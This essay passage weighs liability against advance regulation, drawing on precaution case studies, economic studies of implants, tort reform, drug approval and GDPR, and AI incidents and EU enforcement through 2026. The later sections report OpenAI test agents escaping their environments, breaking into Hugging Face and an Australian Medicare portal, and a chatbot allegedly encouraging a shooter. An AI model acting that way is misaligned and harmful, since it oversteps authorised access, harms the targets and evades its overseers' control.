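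Only two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, despite growing evidence that it was safe for consumers. In a third case, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

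The fourth was a vaccination campaign against swine flu. In 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

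One adviser had suggested a plan similar to a triggered rule: produce the vaccine, but store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner doubt that vaccinating everyone was an obvious mistake, given what people knew at the time.

They conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5 per cent, but only 32 of the cases had a settled answer about whether the danger existed. Of those, 28 dangers were real and four were false alarms, or one in eight. If all the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 36, or about 41 per cent of the list. None of these percentages is the error rate of pre-emptive law in general, because the list contains only cases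 that someone had already criticized.

The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt but argued that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could make even an imaginary risk look real, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published their categories so that others could try.

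Their definition of a false alarm also excludes laws that address a real danger but are far too strict or expensive, which is a common complaint about regulation. They also suggest that governments can quickly correct unnecessary restrictions, but American law required the saccharin warning for more than 20 years.

### What the record leaves out

The agency never counted both false alarms and missed warnings, which it would need to do to support its claim that false alarms are much rarer. Its editors chose cases with help from an advisory board and from members of the Collegium Ramazzini, a society of experts in occupational and environmental health, who had good reason to know about neglected hazards. The authors often had long experience of the hazards they described, which made them well informed but may also have made some of them less willing to doubt the danger.

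The editors asked authors to judge past officials by what people knew at the time, but this cannot fully correct for hindsight. Suppose early research raises suspicions about 100 substances and ten of them prove dangerous. A historian who studies only those ten will find an ignored warning in each case. A government that had acted on every warning would also have restricted 90 harmless substances. The asbestos warnings of 1898 look decisive now partly because we know that asbestos proved dangerous.

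The opposite bias makes successful precautions hard to see. People can compare the number of children thalidomide injured in Europe with the few in the United States, but if every country had refused the drug, Kelsey might be remembered, if at all, for obstructing a useful sedative. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* makes a similar point about technology decisions in general. Once a society chooses one course, the benefits and injuries that another would have brought, perhaps to different people, never occur.

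The six cases above are all famous, and the reasons they are famous make it easy to draw morals from them. A different six could make either policy look better, so even if a clear majority of these cases favored one policy, that would be weak evidence of how often that policy is right.

No collection of cases could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since anyone examining the record would find that humanity had survived, whether the risks had been small or large. In every case here, including asbestos, courts stayed open and legislators could change the law after seeing the damage. The cases can help a government decide how to treat harms of that kind, but they can't show that it could still change the law after a disaster caused by an engineered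 virus or a superintelligence.

Speed is another difference. Winter and Bullock point out that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from a breakthrough to widespread use, while advances in AI take months. Thirteen years passed between the first calculation about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and governments had time to prevent most of the damage. The same careful diplomacy might have come too late for a technology that spread in two years.

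## Statistical studies of what liability and regulation did

Counting patents, products or deaths before and after a law changes can give a more representative picture than famous cases do. These numbers also change for other reasons, so a good study needs a comparison group that the law did not affect. If patents for the affected products fall by 10 per cent while patents for similar products rise by 20 per cent, the law is estimated to have reduced patents by 25 per cent, assuming both groups would have changed at the same rate without it.

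### Lawsuits over medical implants

In the 1980s an American company called Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Some of its implants broke up inside patients, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted it in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and had earned only a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 suits took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

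Women with silicone breast implants were suing silicone suppliers at about the same time. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In a survey from the period, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. No court or legislature had widened the suppliers' liability, but they feared the cost of being sued even if they won.

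Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected other implants, such as heart valves and replacement hips. Using American applications from 1985 to 1995 that led to patents, they compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for medical devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others.

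To test whether implant patents fell because patients had lost confidence in implants, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. American firms' patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, so the loss of suppliers probably explains much of the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

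Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not estimate how many injuries the lawsuits prevented, so their figures don't show whether patients were worse off overall. But the case does show that law that acts only after harm can be expensive, because patients lost access to new devices even though no regulator had banned these materials.

Liability does not always have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and their own earlier work, which found fewer medical device patents in states that reduced doctors' liability. Companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to invent safer products. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits, leading device firms introduced fewer products in the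 categories involved but not in others, and kept patenting at the same rate. The lawsuits also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices.

Galasso and Luo think that what happened with implants could happen again in AI and robotics, where large suppliers may serve many small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose AI model might refuse to supply start-ups that make medical software. It would be less likely to stop building models altogether. DuPont could abandon implants with little loss of revenue because they were a tiny part of its business, but models may be a frontier developer's only business.

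### Tort reform and accidental deaths

From the mid-1980s, many American states passed "tort reforms", which limit lawsuits or the damages that courts can award. If the threat of lawsuits makes people careful, weakening it should lead to more accidents. Rubin and Shepherd tested this in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), using state records from 1981 to 2000. They compared deaths from non-road accidents in states with and without each reform, adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other factors.

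The study estimated that the reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Its main explanation is that lawsuits make medicines, safety equipment and doctors more expensive or harder to find, so some people die for lack of them. The study could not separate this from other explanations, such as people taking more care when they expect less compensation.

The total combines several reforms with different results:

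| Reform | Change in deaths, main estimate | Change in deaths, allowing for each state's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on manufacturers' liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the time before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% |
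| Letting juries hear about insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

The right-hand column matters because accidental deaths may already have been falling faster in some states than in others. If those states also passed reforms, the main estimate would include the existing decline in the reforms' apparent effect. Once Rubin and Shepherd allowed for this, three of the four apparent reductions could easily have been due to chance, and the evidence for the fourth, associated with the cap on damages for pain and suffering, was weak. The clearest remaining result was that deducting insurance payments from damages was associated with more deaths. This reform can leave the person who caused an accident paying nothing, so the result fits the ordinary theory that liability makes people careful.

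The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns against limits on lawsuits, attacked an early version of the study in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies on Junk Science* (2005). "Junk science" is too harsh for a study that published checks that weaken its own findings, but the 24,000 figure is much less certain than it looks. The trade press report *State tort reform measures mean fewer deaths*, from Liability Risk and Insurance, gives Rubin's total for the same years as 14,222.

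In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) estimated that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 had the opposite effect on road deaths, leading to about 7,500 more. Stricter standards of proof for punitive damages were associated with more deaths on the roads, but with fewer deaths in their main estimate for other accidents.

Economists also disagree about the effects of reforming joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Rubin and Shepherd found an increase in road deaths and no clear effect on deaths elsewhere. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that reform was associated with fewer accidental deaths, and suggested that potential wrongdoers took more care. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply joint and several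 liability to frontier developers, but neither result is a reliable guide to how they would respond. The deaths studied came mostly from accidents such as falls, poisonings and car crashes, and the wrongdoers were rarely companies deciding whether to release a new technology.

### Drug approval after 1962

Before 1962, drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe. Amendments that Congress passed that year also required them to show that it worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decisions.

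In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether patients gained from the amendments. He reported that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he built a model from 15 years of earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

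A model based on 15 observations could miss some other cause, such as chemists running out of easy discoveries. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, although Peltzman's model accounted for that drop. His comparison with Britain helps check for other causes, because British companies would have faced the same shortage of ideas. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. Peltzman's model implied a fall of about 66 per cent for the later period. He thought the British comparison understated the effect, because British firms also developed drugs for the American market.

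Having fewer new drugs harms patients only if some of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been deceiving doctors before 1962, doctors would have lost interest in the new drugs as they gained experience with them, but on the whole they did not. Hospitals, which had expert buyers, at first bought fewer of the new drugs than other customers did, but about as many after four years. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

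One of Peltzman's own checks gave a result more favorable to the amendments. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he counted drugs that might not work or that seemed to offer no advantage over cheaper ones. They made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70, a drop of about half in their share. Peltzman thought the difference might be due to chance and that the money involved was small. But with so few drugs, chance is hard to rule out even if the law did work.

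The larger gap is that the article leaves out safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study. The amount patients will pay for a drug is also a poor measure of dangers they don't know about. Pregnant women bought thalidomide willingly, and Peltzman's method would have counted those sales as a benefit until doctors recognized the birth defects.

*Peltzman Revisited* (2022) applies a similar approach to two recent cases in which the government eased drug regulation. After changes in 2017 made it easier to sell generic drugs, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The article estimates that lower prices benefited patients more than the resulting loss of innovation hurt them. It also finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence that delay can do great harm in an emergency. It is weaker evidence against reviewing drugs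 at all, since the vaccine makers had still run large trials before the public received the vaccines.

### Apps and European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and, in many cases, to get users' consent before using it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

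Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They report that more than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that launches of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have found users. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in launches would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

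Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps. Its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, and it had already been losing apps before then.

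This objection is convincing for the figure on apps that disappeared, but less so for the figure on launches. Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's policies cannot easily explain. In their survey of German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. But launches began to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or something else may have been discouraging them.

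A comparison group would help settle this, but the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever the company is based. Janßen and colleagues therefore struggled to find apps that the law did not affect. Economists who study AI laws may face the same problem, because developers often sell one model everywhere and may change it for all customers to satisfy one government.

### Costs are easier to count than benefits

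Researchers can count how many fewer new products appear after a law changes, because patent offices and app stores keep records of them, but no register lists the injuries prevented by a safer implant or the data misuse that a law prevented. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, partly because of an existing trend, but they did not put a value on the extra privacy. Looking only at the lost products in these studies may therefore make both liability and regulation seem worse than they are.

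The figures for lost products aren't enough to tell whether liability or regulation does more harm. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent and app launches by 47 per cent, but a new heart valve is more likely to save lives than a new game. The two laws also protected people against different things. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need to measure both the products lost and the harm avoided when governments applied each to the same danger.

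Rubin and Shepherd came closer to measuring harm because they counted deaths. They could do so because accidental deaths are common, authorities record them, and the law differed from state to state.

### Averages and catastrophes

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe in each state, and a safety law halves that chance. Rubin and Shepherd's records cover about 1,000 state-years (50 states and the District of Columbia over 20 years). The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that many state-years would be 37 per cent without the law and 61 per cent with it in force throughout. A record with no catastrophes would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked. A researcher would need records of roughly 70 catastrophes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards.

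An average can also hide a change for the worse. Imagine a reform that prevents 1,000 ordinary deaths a year but raises the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000:

Ordinary deaths prevented: 1,000 a year

Extra expected deaths from catastrophe: 0.00001 × 100 million = 1,000 a year

On average, the reform saves no lives. But there is a more than 99.9 per cent chance that the catastrophe will not occur within 20 years, and researchers would then correctly report that the reform had saved 20,000 lives. Their count would leave out the risk of catastrophe, which is half of the reform's expected effect.

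Evidence about ordinary accidents may not even show the direction in which people would respond to the threat of a catastrophe. DuPont withdrew from implants because it had plenty of money to lose and little to gain. By contrast, a $10 billion firm that might cause $1 trillion of harm could lose at most 1% of what it might destroy. Stronger liability could therefore drive a careful supplier out of a fairly safe market while barely affecting a firm that could cause a catastrophe.

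Researchers can partly make up for the lack of catastrophes by counting near misses, such as when a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory but infects nobody. Near misses are more common, so a study could show whether a law reduces them. That would be evidence about catastrophes only if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. Weil's punitive damages depend on the same assumption. A rule that stops careless technicians from spilling samples might do nothing about someone who releases a virus on purpose.

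## What the law did after AI systems caused harm

Rubin and Shepherd had 20 years of state records on accidental deaths. Nobody has comparable records for AI, because few lawsuits about it have ended. For now, the best way to see how reactive law treats AI is to follow individual cases from the harm to the legal response. Four are fairly well documented:

| Incident | Date | How the company's part came to light | First formal step | Position in late 2026 |
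|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a Florida teenager | February 2024 | His mother found his conversations with chatbots | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | April 2025 | The accused man's messages to ChatGPT | Criminal investigation, April 2026 | No ruling by October |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI said its own AI agents were responsible | Letter from 15 states, August 2026 | Federal inquiry and California lawsuit under way |
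| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI emailed the government in September | Government review, September 2026 | No penalty; new law planned for 2027 |

### A teenager's death and a private settlement

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his relationships with the chatbots only after his death. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders that year and licensed the company's technology for $2.7 billion. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards for children and had not responded adequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

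Garcia relied on the general law of negligence and defective products, not on a statute about AI. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, which meant arguing that Garcia should lose even if everything she alleged was true. They claimed that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) quotes her. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's replies.)

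The judge did not directly address Section 230, the statute that blocked Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online over a stranger's messages. The statute may not protect chatbot companies, because their own systems write the messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms, including who paid and how much. The agreements still needed court approval (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. Twenty-three months after the death, other parents could cite one encouraging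 ruling from a trial judge, which no other court has to follow.

### The Florida State University shooting

Garcia's son had used the product himself, but the people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 were bystanders. The gunman killed two and wounded six. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI in May 2026, seeking compensation and more safeguards. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reports the family's allegations that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

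A company is usually not liable for a customer's crime that it could not have foreseen. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, 18 months after the shooting, the widow of one of the victims was still arguing that the First Amendment did not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

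Whether a company could have foreseen harm depends on what it knew, which outsiders may be unable to discover. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally before the attack, but the company did not alert the authorities. Altman apologized in April, and seven families sued the same month. The families have a stronger argument than the Florida plaintiffs that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, but only because the internal warning became public.

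State governments have also sued. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the university shooting. In June he brought a civil suit against the company and Altman, accusing them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers. Eight states sued in October over the chatbot's effects on children. Lawyers have been able to bring claims about chatbots under existing law, but most of these cases have not reached a judgment, so it is not yet clear whether such claims can win.

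### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so the victim knew within days who was behind the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

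Officials responded within weeks. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand information. They said the company might have broken existing consumer protection and privacy laws. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October.

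Hawley relied heavily on a report by METR, an independent research organization. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI but did not determine when the company learned of the agents' behaviour. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. A Senate subcommittee can demand documents from a company and embarrass it, but cannot fine it. Legislation is also unlikely to follow quickly, because even narrow attempts by Congress to regulate technology have failed over the years, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

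The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has more power. On 30 September an official revealed an inquiry covering the whole industry. On 14 October the agency sent demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and to Anthropic, a rival developer that had reported incidents of its own. It demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Under its general statute, the FTC can order a company to change its practices but usually cannot fine it for a first violation.

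California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two general laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Both are civil laws, so the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended an attack. The state alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous.

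The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 such incidents as one violation each by both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Still, $400,000 is far less than the billions that Weil would have juries award after a near miss.

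The more important request is for an injunction. If California wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how it may test models in future. A lawsuit over past harm would then have created a rule to prevent future harm, though only for one company and based on one case. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups went much further in a separate November suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for further AI development to be suspended, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a report from the Russian marketing website Sostav.

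OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the state's claims by 17 November, when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case. The suit still counts against the worry that governments will spare an industry that enriches them. California had attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus (L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

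### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Emails released in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates:

- 19 June: The agent enters the portal.
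- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of past runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff notice the email.
- 15 September: They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
- 19 September: By about this date, the news has reached the prime minister's office.

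The government heard nothing about the incident for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least 29 more to report it. A legal duty to report promptly could have shortened only the delay after discovery, because OpenAI couldn't report an incident it didn't know about. The government then took nine days to pass the message to its own leaders.

OpenAI said its agent had not reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the government did not expect OpenAI to face consequences. Nobody tested that view in court, and the federal police said they had not investigated because they had received no formal report of a crime.

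A criminal case would have been difficult anyway, because hacking offences generally require that a person intended to gain access, and OpenAI described the incident as unintentional. The government has therefore asked officials to consider an offence of failing to prevent hacking by an AI system. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new regulator, mandatory safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, which would not apply to the June incident.

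### Whether the law changed the companies' conduct

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products or practices before any court ordered them to. Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits. In October 2025, five months after the judge let Garcia's case proceed, the company said it would stop people under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI began changing ChatGPT after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company in August 2025. The next month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a reporter that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

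The timing fits the economists' theory that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. But the lawsuits also brought bad publicity, and a company might have made the same changes to keep its customers. Galasso and Luo could compare American implant makers with foreign ones, but here no similar company received the publicity without the lawsuits.

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face intrusion look more voluntary. In August, before the FTC's inquiry became public and California sued, it published a technical report, called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments. But the 15 states had written to it that month, and its managers could guess that more legal pressure would follow. Anthropic warned investors in the papers for its planned stock market listing that the FTC inquiry could bring large costs and changes to the design of its models,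 so at least one developer thinks legal pressure could affect its products.

Voluntary changes may also be insufficient. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after the company had tightened security. The state says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two hours before anyone intervened. A company can also drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive. A court order is harder to drop, but none of these cases had produced one by mid-November.

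### Adapting to AI or arriving late

People who favour relying on general law can point to these cases. Legislators did not have to foresee companion chatbots for Garcia to sue over one, and California did not need an AI statute to bring its case. Prosecutors and plaintiffs chose laws that fit what had happened, as Dickinson recommends. The companies started making changes long before any final judgment. Even FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who serves in an administration hostile to heavy regulation, says companies should answer for harm their chatbots cause.

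The same cases also support the opposite view. The only case to end took almost two years and produced no public finding of fault. In Australia, existing law seems to have provided no penalty. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security News Wire, cites both Garcia's case and the Hugging Face attack. It argues that current American rules are a patchwork aimed at particular technologies, and that lawmakers should start from the interests AI can harm, such as privacy and safety.

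The more serious weakness of lawsuits seems to be that they depend on disclosure. Garcia could read her son's conversations, but the Australian government learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI chose to report it. California says that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control by the time of the suit. Many of these may have harmed nobody, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks. But outsiders cannot sue over incidents they have never heard of, which weakens deterrence in the way Shavell described. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australian law left disclosure to the companies' discretion when the Medicare incident came to light. OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. Such a duty is pre-emptive law, but it would also give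 plaintiffs the evidence they need.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The deaths were terrible for the families, but every court stayed open and every defendant could probably have paid ordinary damages. The cases therefore test reactive law under favorable conditions. An 83-day silence about government health statistics did little damage. If an agent had instead helped someone release an engineered virus, the epidemic could have reached every continent before the email arrived.

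## What AI laws passed in advance have done

No Australian law required OpenAI to report its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. The European Union and California had passed AI laws with reporting duties before the incidents of 2026, so there is now a little evidence of how such laws work.

### What the EU requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

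Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their developers must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce large-scale risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its equipment against intruders

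These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the law firm WSGR explains. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

A developer does not need permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are closer to licensing because makers must show that these systems meet the act's requirements before selling them. But amendments have postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people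 without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Whether the EU can stop a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) described the mention of recalls as new.

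*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds a faster procedure for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, including its weights and anything the company's own employees can see.

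The Commission could use these powers before anyone was hurt. But the urgent order requires an apparent violation, so the Commission would find it harder to use against a developer that followed every rule and still built something dangerous.

Unreleased models are a bigger difficulty. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, so say that the act does not cover testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

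On that reading, the act is reactive for unreleased models, because the Commission has to wait for an escape. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). This second reading would oblige companies to take precautions before a test, though they could challenge it in court.

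### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office used one set to ask developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office.

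The duty to publish had applied to new models for a year, so that second group is some evidence that a duty can achieve little without enforcement. But some of these companies may have sold only older models, which were not yet covered. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

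OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes. The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November, 131 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

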